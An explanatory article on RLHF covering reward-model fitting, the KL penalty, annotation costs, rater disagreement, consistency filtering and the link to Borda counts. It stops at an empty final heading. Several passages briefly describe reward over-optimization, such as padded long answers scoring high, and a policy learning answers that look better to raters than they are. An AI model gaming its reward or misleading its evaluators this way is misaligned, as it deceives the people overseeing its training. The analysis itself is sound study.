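# Learning AI values from many human raters and from a learned reward model

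## Where the raters' judgments go in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on people's opinions of its answers. After pretraining alone, a model can only continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

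Part of that further training relies on raters, who may be contractors, panel members or ordinary users. The developer uses their judgments of model answers in training. Raters cannot read every answer the model produces during training, so most developers fit a reward model to the judgments they have collected. The reward model gives any answer a numerical score, which is used in place of a rater's judgment. Learning from many people and learning from a reward model are usually two stages of one procedure. Procedures differ in how much of the raters' disagreement reaches the trained model, and in whether training pushes the model to satisfy people or to score well on a formula fitted to their judgments.

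### One comparison, followed through

Developers begin by fine-tuning the pretrained model on answers that people have written, so that it behaves roughly like an assistant. The model can now be thought of as a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The developers sample two answers to the same prompt, and a rater makes a comparison by picking the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing answers is easier than composing an ideal one.

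Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer, perhaps for the name, the caveat or the fuller sentence, but the comparison records only the choice. In the standard procedure both answers usually come from the model in training or an earlier version of it, but the arithmetic is the same.

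To use the comparison, the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If one output leads by one point, the predicted chance that the rater will prefer it is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate one player's chance of beating another from the difference in their ratings.

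The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next token, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters until the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the two South African answers start with equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It would be 0.13 if GPT-4's answer were two points ahead and 2.13 if "Jacob Zuma" were two points ahead, so the corrections are largest when the scores rank the answers in the opposite order from the rater. Each correction also moves the scores of other answers with similar features, which is how a reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

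The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. It also doesn't include who the rater is. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 points, the same as if each of the 100 chose A 70% of the time. The rater's identity is part of the hidden context, which affects the judgment but is never given to the reward model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object that this treats conflicting values as noise around a shared truth. They show that, under idealized conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda score, the average probability that an answer is preferred to another one drawn from the pool.

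With a reward model in hand, the developer goes back to the policy. The training loop samples answers, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. Formally, it looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers over the training prompts. The second is a penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one comes to favor answers that the old one rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before costs about 0.05 points of score. (Halpern and colleagues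 write the coefficient as β⁻¹, so in their formulas a large β means a weak penalty.)

The penalty exists because the scores are trustworthy only near the kind of answer that raters have seen. A policy that moves far enough from those answers will find ones that score high but have little merit. Training past that point is called over-optimization. Lambert describes much of the craft as deciding how to use a "KL budget", a limit on the distance from the starting policy.

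Even within the budget, optimization amplifies small differences in reward. The exact solution of the objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, Bradley–Terry implies that raters prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.02, the exact solution multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by e⁵, or nearly 150. Real training runs only approximate this solution, but they shift the odds in the same direction, and Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

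For this step, InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists the more recent algorithms RLOO, GRPO and GSPO, which compare each answer with a group of other answers to the same prompt and so don't need the extra network that PPO uses. With any of these algorithms, the raters' judgments reach the policy only through r.

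### What live rating would cost

The simplest design would skip the reward model and have people rate every answer as the policy produces it. If a training run samples one million answers and each takes a minute to rate, the run would need about 16,700 hours of rating, which would cost about $830,000 at $50 an hour.

The assumptions are rough but fair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a family of reward models, each comparison took a person between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, so a million would cost $100,000 to $700,000. Time is a bigger problem than money. The team had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, and at that pace a million would take six to ten years. Harder material costs more because it takes longer to judge. *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports an average of more than eight minutes for one class of questions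 about images. Computation is much cheaper than annotation. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example, while an hour on a rented graphics processor, at $1.75, was enough to fine-tune a mid-sized model on about 10,000 examples.

Christiano and colleagues met the same obstacle when they trained simulated robots and Atari players, which need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They judged that rewarding the agent directly would take too much human time, so they fitted a reward model to human comparisons covering less than 1% of the agent's experience. They estimated that this cut the human input by a factor of about 1,000. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

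Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general-purpose assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, known as the InstructGPT paper. The procedure above is essentially theirs. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, on prompts from a set of about 33,000, and each ranking yielded up to 36 comparisons. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

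Each InstructGPT run scored about 256,000 sampled answers. At one minute per answer and $50 an hour, human raters could have done this for about $213,000, which a large company could pay once. But the raters would have had to be paid again for every run, including failed experiments. The reward model saved money mostly because the team reused it for all its PPO runs, at three model sizes.

Old judgments become less useful as the policy changes, which limits their reuse. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong-playing agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Developers can ask the raters for new comparisons of the current policy's answers. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, as opposed to offline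 RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons.

### Four arrangements

There are other places to put the raters' judgments besides a single reward model. Four arrangements cover most of the research.

| Arrangement | What judges a newly sampled answer | What happens when two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings as live reward | A person, during training | Each rating pushes the policy its own way |
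| Direct alignment on stored judgments | Usually nothing: training reuses answers that raters have already judged | Both judgments enter one loss for the policy |
| Pooled reward model | One scorer fitted to everybody's comparisons | The two choices merge into one score |
| Reward models that keep raters or groups apart | Several scorers, or one that also receives the rater's identity or group | Both views keep a score until someone decides how to combine them |

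Live rating is the oldest approach and the least used in practice. In COACH, an algorithm from 2017, a trainer's positive or negative feedback adjusted the agent directly, and the agent learned only while the trainer was present. Direct alignment instead trains the policy on previously collected comparisons or ratings, without a separate reward model. The best-known methods of this type are DPO (direct preference optimization) and KTO, which needs only ratings of single answers. Direct alignment removes a training stage, but it still pools the raters' judgments unless the developer takes steps to separate them.

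InstructGPT used a pooled reward model. Its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so pooling their judgments could lose real disagreement. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, which makes it impossible to tell whether a label reflects a view other raters would dispute or a careless mistake. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that following the average rater is always right. They suggested training models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, which is the idea behind the fourth arrangement.

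Developers now combine training on raters' judgments with other kinds of training. Tülu 3, which Lambert uses as his open example, was trained on about a million instruction-tuning examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then briefly with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Leading developers now run many rounds of training and no longer publish the details. Raters matter less when a program can check the answer, but they still matter for tone, advice, tact and contested questions, which are where their judgments differ.

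### Three tests

Diversity concerns whose values the trained model reflects. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. Six raters in ten prefer an answer that starts from the carer's own limits, and four prefer one that starts from family duty. If the trained model always gives the first answer, it satisfies the majority, but the other four raters' preference has no effect on what users see. A large set of comparisons can also come from only a few people, as with Skywork-Reward-V2, which had fewer than 20 annotators. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, found it unclear how developers should collect and use feedback on such subjective matters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

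A training signal is robust if it still tracks human judgment after a policy has been optimized against it. Suppose someone who cannot sleep asks for advice, and raters rightly prefer a five-line reply to a one-line reply. The reward model extends the pattern and gives even longer replies higher scores, so training the policy to raise its score leads it to produce two pages of headings and bullet points. The raters' comparisons were honest and sensible, but the reward model's scores stopped matching human judgment for replies longer than any the raters had compared.

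Manipulability concerns who can skew the result. A rater who slightly prefers short recipes, and suspects that the others like long ones, can give every long recipe the lowest mark to pull down its average. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Developers also skew the result, sometimes by accident. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and suspect this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The policy can also shift the raters' judgments if training favors answers that look better to them than they are.

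For text that strongly affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from that group. This would keep the group's view from being lost in the average, but it would also make each of those raters a more valuable target for bribery or impersonation.

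## Recruiting raters and finding out what their disagreements mean

Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving a minority extra weight, but this only works if the developer knows who its raters are and can tell a minority view from a careless rating. Developers get ratings from contractors they hire, from panels that researchers have recruited to resemble a wider population, and from their own users, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

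### Contractors, panels and users

Drawing on leaked documents about OpenAI, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that hundreds of paid contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's replies. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques candidate answers. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on the 404 Media report, gives the rating scale as one to seven. Contractors check for flattery and for answers in which ChatGPT poses as a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to".

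One contractor, whose job paid more than $50 an hour, told 404 Media that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Changing guidelines create disagreements that don't reflect differences of opinion. If a rater gives an emoji-filled answer a six in June and a three in August, she may have changed her mind, or OpenAI may have changed its rule about emojis. Nobody can tell later which happened unless someone records which guidelines applied to each rating.

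Cox's (2026) follow-up, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that some had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. Reviewers watch for repeated words, heavy use of em dashes and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to run AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell suspected contractors what raised the suspicion. A rater who submits a chatbot's verdict as her own gives the developer a model's opinion when it paid for a person's. Another contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose.

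Tight deadlines also make ratings worse. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian report on Google's paid raters. One of them had 30 minutes per task when she started. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each.

The company that hires a contractor knows who she is, but the people who study her ratings seldom do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier public datasets had either one rater per comparison or a single label that merged several raters' choices.

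PRISM, the dataset that supplied the South African example, contains much more about its raters. It recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including two samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Raters received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and were asked about their preferences in general as well as about particular answers. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile, so researchers can look for patterns by age, country or stated values. Most countries still have fewer raters than the average of 20, because the British and American samples make up a large share of the 1,500.

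Recruiting a wide range of raters achieves little if the answers they compare are all alike. If both answers recommend a care home for a parent, a rater who thinks the family should look after the parent can't record that view. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 15,000 people whose preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. The survey was done for Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset of comparisons from five countries.

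Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are judging answers to their own questions, so they don't have to guess what the person asking wanted. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, and if one in a thousand clicked once a week, OpenAI would collect about 900,000 ratings a week. But users choose whether to respond, so the ratings can misrepresent what most users think. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer, and 800 like it and 200 don't. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click, the developer receives eight thumbs up and ten thumbs down.

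A click also comes without an explanation. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, was too long, or refused an unreasonable request. The developer has the conversation but, unlike PRISM, has not asked the user about age, politics or values.

### How the choice of raters changes the model

Ali and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on different subsets of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

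Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the models' emotional awareness by about 5 points, and so did training on White raters' judgments instead of Black raters'. Conservative and Black raters had given the same answers higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White raters had, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less.

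Raters within each of these groups disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore gives only a weak clue to how that person will rate a particular answer.

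How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than who the raters were. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models. The reduction was 22.9 points when they averaged the ratings for each answer, 15.8 when they took the majority rating, and 3.9 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should stop treating it as noise.

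The results only partly support that conclusion. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 were unanimous, and training on so few would have had a weak effect anyway. Averaging also hides who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to come from keeping the strength of people's judgments. If three raters give an answer toxicity scores of 2, 2 and 5, a majority vote gives 2, while the average is 3.

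The comparison of rating scales fits this explanation. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points with five-point ratings, but by only 19.8 when the researchers collapsed the same ratings into "agree" and "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones. All of these figures measure success by how toxic GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs, though, and a model can become less toxic without representing its raters any better.

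### Why raters disagree

Suppose one rater chooses the answer that starts from family duty in response to the question about moving an ageing parent into a care home. She may have clicked the wrong button or followed an old version of the guidelines. She may take "helpful" to mean comforting, while other raters take it to mean practical. She may never have thought about the matter, and have chosen family duty because the previous prompt was about a wedding. Or she may believe that children should look after their parents at home.

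The dataset contains the same choice in every case, but the developer should respond differently to each. They should correct a wrong click, replace outdated guidelines, and give less weight to an opinion that the rater made up on the spot. If raters understand "helpful" differently, the developer can ask separate questions about comfort and practical use. Only the belief about parents is a minority view that a developer might want to preserve.

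Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer. The researchers set aside cases in which every rater had at most a slight preference. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these cases and identified ten causes, which they grouped into four classes: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

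| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Two kinds of hot pot compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
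| Style: technical depth | Schrödinger's cat explained with more or less quantum theory | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two ways to refuse | A milder or firmer objection to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
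| Errors | Two doubtful answers to a question about algorithms | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual taste, and errors appeared in at most a quarter of them. Two of the refusal categories are absent from HelpSteer2, so the causes researchers find depend on which prompts they collect.

But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the raters. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, length looks like the reason the raters split, even if two of them were choosing at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about which causes applied. Their study shows how the competing answers differed, but not whether the raters held settled opinions about those differences.

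Some disagreement arises only because the question makes raters choose between answers they all find acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers won majority approval. A question about when Malaysia became independent has two defensible answers, 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A method that keeps only the winning answer would discard the other.

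The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The short reasons that participants wrote for each verdict are better evidence, because some describe a coherent local or cultural point of view that a random choice would not produce.

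Opinions made up on the spot are the hardest cause of disagreement to detect. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research into the problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Many seem to have had no opinion and to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

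Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types: genuine preferences, non-attitudes, constructed preferences and measurement artifacts. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is one the person assembles from whatever comes to mind, which is why people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, as when a rater misunderstands it or doesn't read the answer. The researchers would train on genuine preferences, drop or downweight non-attitudes, elicit constructed preferences more carefully, and fix the task where it fails.

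They mainly check for consistency, reasoning that someone with a real preference should express it again when asked the same question. They acknowledge that this won't reveal when raters interpret a word differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting and one who takes it to mean informative can each answer consistently. Asking about separate qualities helps, and it shows how much a single overall rating leaves out. When Ali and colleagues did this, raters who judged an answer emotionally aware also judged it toxic about a fifth of the time.

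### Asking the same people twice

Suppose five raters compare two answers. If all of them choose at random, 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes are 3–2 splits, so they split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases. Now suppose that the raters come from a population with two stable blocs, in which 60% always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. The chance of a 3–2 split is

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 10 · 0.6² · 0.4³ = 57.6%

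A developer would need nearly 800 comparisons to distinguish a 57.6% rate of 3–2 splits from a 62.5% rate with reasonable confidence, and all of them would have to divide people 60/40. One round of ratings can also never distinguish the blocs from raters who all lean towards A without being settled. If each of these raters chooses A 60% of the time, the chance of a 3–2 split is again exactly 57.6%.

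Putting the same question to the same five people a second time settles the matter much faster.

| How the raters choose | 3–2 split in one round | All five repeat their choice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Each picks A 60% of the time | 57.6% | 3.8% |
| Stable 60/40 blocs | 57.6% | 100% |
| The same blocs, but each rater slips 10% of the time | 59.3% | 37.1% |

People with real views sometimes slip, so the last row is the most realistic version of the blocs. Even there, the chance that all five raters repeat their choices is about ten times as high as it is for raters who choose at random or only lean one way. Individual raters also become easier to judge, because a bloc member who sometimes slips repeats her choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random.

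PRISM contains some accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange with the same model twice and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

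The researchers picked these cases because the scores had changed, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of the unstable ratings, not of all ratings. The label also depends on the researchers' sense of what a person could have an opinion about. PRISM's raters saw several answers to a prompt together, and a rater might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 on its own and much less beside a friendlier one.

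To study how wording affects ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

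There were only three pairs, and results varied between them. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 5% of cases for a pair about Goldman Sachs and in 24% for the reactor pair. On average, raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second. Many may have thought that ignoring alarms made the request worse, in which case the prompts were not quite equivalent.

### What a consistency filter removes

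A developer could then drop the inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, dropping the less consistent half would move average ratings by about 6.6 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues put the change at about 13 points, but that is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves, which is about twice the change in the overall average. They also report that dropping inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts, and this figure overstates the effect too.

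The researchers counted changed verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking the majority verdict, treating a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The total of 28 is close to the published 18.6% if the dataset has 150 prompts, in which case dropping the inconsistent raters changes about 11% of verdicts. Dropping a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all 17.

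In this part of the study, the researchers measured inconsistency without repeating questions. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance they would expect from the same number of her scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

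A rater who gives every prompt about weapons a 95 gets a very low ratio and counts as consistent. A rater who gives 5 to a question about a museum's cannon and 100 to a request for a bomb recipe gets a much higher ratio, even though she might give the same scores next week. A filter based on this ratio can therefore remove people who judge case by case and keep people who judge by topic.

Filtering out raters with high ratios would also change the standard of judgment in PluriHarms. Raters with higher ratios tended to find prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments bias the data towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that permissive raters pay more attention to the details of each request. If so, a developer who filters them out makes the model stricter while believing that the filter only removed noise.

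Ghafouri and colleagues also found that gender, ethnicity, age, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among 97 raters, so the filter probably doesn't exclude one demographic group in particular. Most raters were more consistent than random grouping would predict. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

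Filtering raters by whether they answer a repeated question the same way would be safer, but it would penalize a rater who is torn between two values or who changed her scores because the guidelines changed. It could also make a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's verdicts look like the most reliable person on the project, since a chatbot will often give the same answer to the same question.

Repeat checks are cheap for contractors. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't remember the earlier answer. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time could score from about 60% to nearly 100%, so 20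 repeats are enough to flag most people who choose at random but not to rank the rest. Testing for the effect of wording as well raises the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study with interviews and a second session a week or two later adds at least 50%.

Panels are harder to check because a person has to judge 400 items to get 20 repeats at a rate of 5%, and the participants in Ali and colleagues' study judged five answers each. The largest panels therefore provide the least evidence about whether each person's view is stable. Researchers could call back part of a panel for a second session, or ask for written reasons, as Chua and colleagues did. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend offering an "unsure" option. In surveys, the pattern of answers changes a lot when people can say they don't know. If five raters split 3–2, an "unsure" option might show that two of them had no preference.

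## What a single reward model does with disagreement

Even after a developer fixes its guidelines and drops careless ratings, some raters will still want different things from a model. Most developers fit a single reward model to all the raters' comparisons. This estimates the raters' shared standard if they have one and disagree only by mistake. If their values conflict, fitting works as an election in which the answers are the candidates, each comparison is a vote between two of them, and the loss function sets the voting rule.

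That rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, notes that a candidate's total equals the number of head-to-head votes it wins. Dividing that total by the largest possible total gives the Borda score, which is between 0 and 1.

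### From the loss function to the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda score when the data are unlimited, raters compare every pair equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

Take one prompt and a fixed pool of answers, and write p(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. Each pair adds this much to the average loss:

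−p(y, z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − p(z, y) · log σ( r(z) − r(y) )

If r(y) rises slightly, this amount changes at the rate σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − p(y, z), which is the predicted share of votes for y minus the actual share. Raising y's score therefore reduces the loss on pairs where the model predicts too few votes for y, and increases it on pairs where the model predicts too many. At the minimum, these effects cancel out across all of y's opponents:

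sum over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = sum over z of p(y, z)

If we divide both sides by the number of opponents, the left side is the average vote share the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's Borda score. Fitting makes the two equal for every answer, but the model's predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

The last step shows that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. Counting each answer as tying with itself adds ½ to both sides. The left side is then the same function for every answer, f(t) = the sum of σ( t − r(z) ) over the whole pool, evaluated at that answer's fitted score. Because σ is increasing, f is too, so the answer with the larger total on the right must have the higher fitted score.

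If one answer wins every vote, no finite score is high enough to minimize the loss. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to raters who disagree.

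An answer's Borda score depends on the pool of answers it is compared with, as well as on its own merits. The Stanford chapter warns that developers often collect extra comparisons of certain kinds of answer, such as long or controversial ones, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. In either case, the fitted scores no longer follow the simple Borda count, and the developer may not know what rule they follow instead.

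### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate one consequence with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students, but the poorer users badly need the information.

In a numerical example, answer P mentions the grants and answer N doesn't. Sixty percent of raters value N at 10 and P at 9, and the other 40% value P at 10 and N at 0. P has the higher average value, 9.4 against 6.0. But if each rater picks the answer she values more, N wins 60% of the votes, and the fitted score favors N by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of N over P by 1.5⁵⁰, which is more than 600 million. The chatbot would almost never mention the grants, even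 though the majority only slightly prefers the answer that omits them.

A better formula applied to the same votes can't solve this. Suppose the strong feelings were on the other side, so that the 60% valued N at 10 and P at 0, while the 40% valued P at 10 and N at 9. The votes would still split 60–40, but N would now have the higher average, 9.6 against 4.0. Any method that uses only the votes must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

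Raters reveal something about how much they care when their choices vary. Suppose they choose with the probabilities that Bradley–Terry implies, using these values as scores. In the original Pell Grant example, the 60% would pick N only 73% of the time, because they are nearly indifferent, and the 40% would almost never pick it. N would then win 44% of the votes, and the fitted score would favor P by about 0.25. But N would win again if the 60% picked it more than 83% of the time. This would happen if a developer asked each rater several times and kept only her most common answer.

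Even when raters hesitate in this way, their votes don't reliably reveal average values. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two raters and two answers, any method's estimate of the average values can be arbitrarily wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is equivalent to replacing each rater's value for an answer with its percentile among her values for the whole pool, then averaging the percentiles across raters. This loses the size of the gaps between answers. With two answers in the pool, a gap of one point and a gap of ten both become the difference between first and second place. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would keep the gaps, and ordinary regression on the ratings would recover the averages of 9.4 and 6.0. Ratings would also give more influence to people who use the ends of the scale, whether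 or not they feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that favoring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in itself.

The hidden context can also be the question the rater was answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested all three on prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful reply.

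| Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | More helpful answer identified, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the cases. Few developers would choose that compromise if asked directly. It came from mixing two sets of votes without recording which question each vote answered. The researchers tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained on them, so the figures don't show how often a finished chatbot would comply. They propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one.

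### Near-copies

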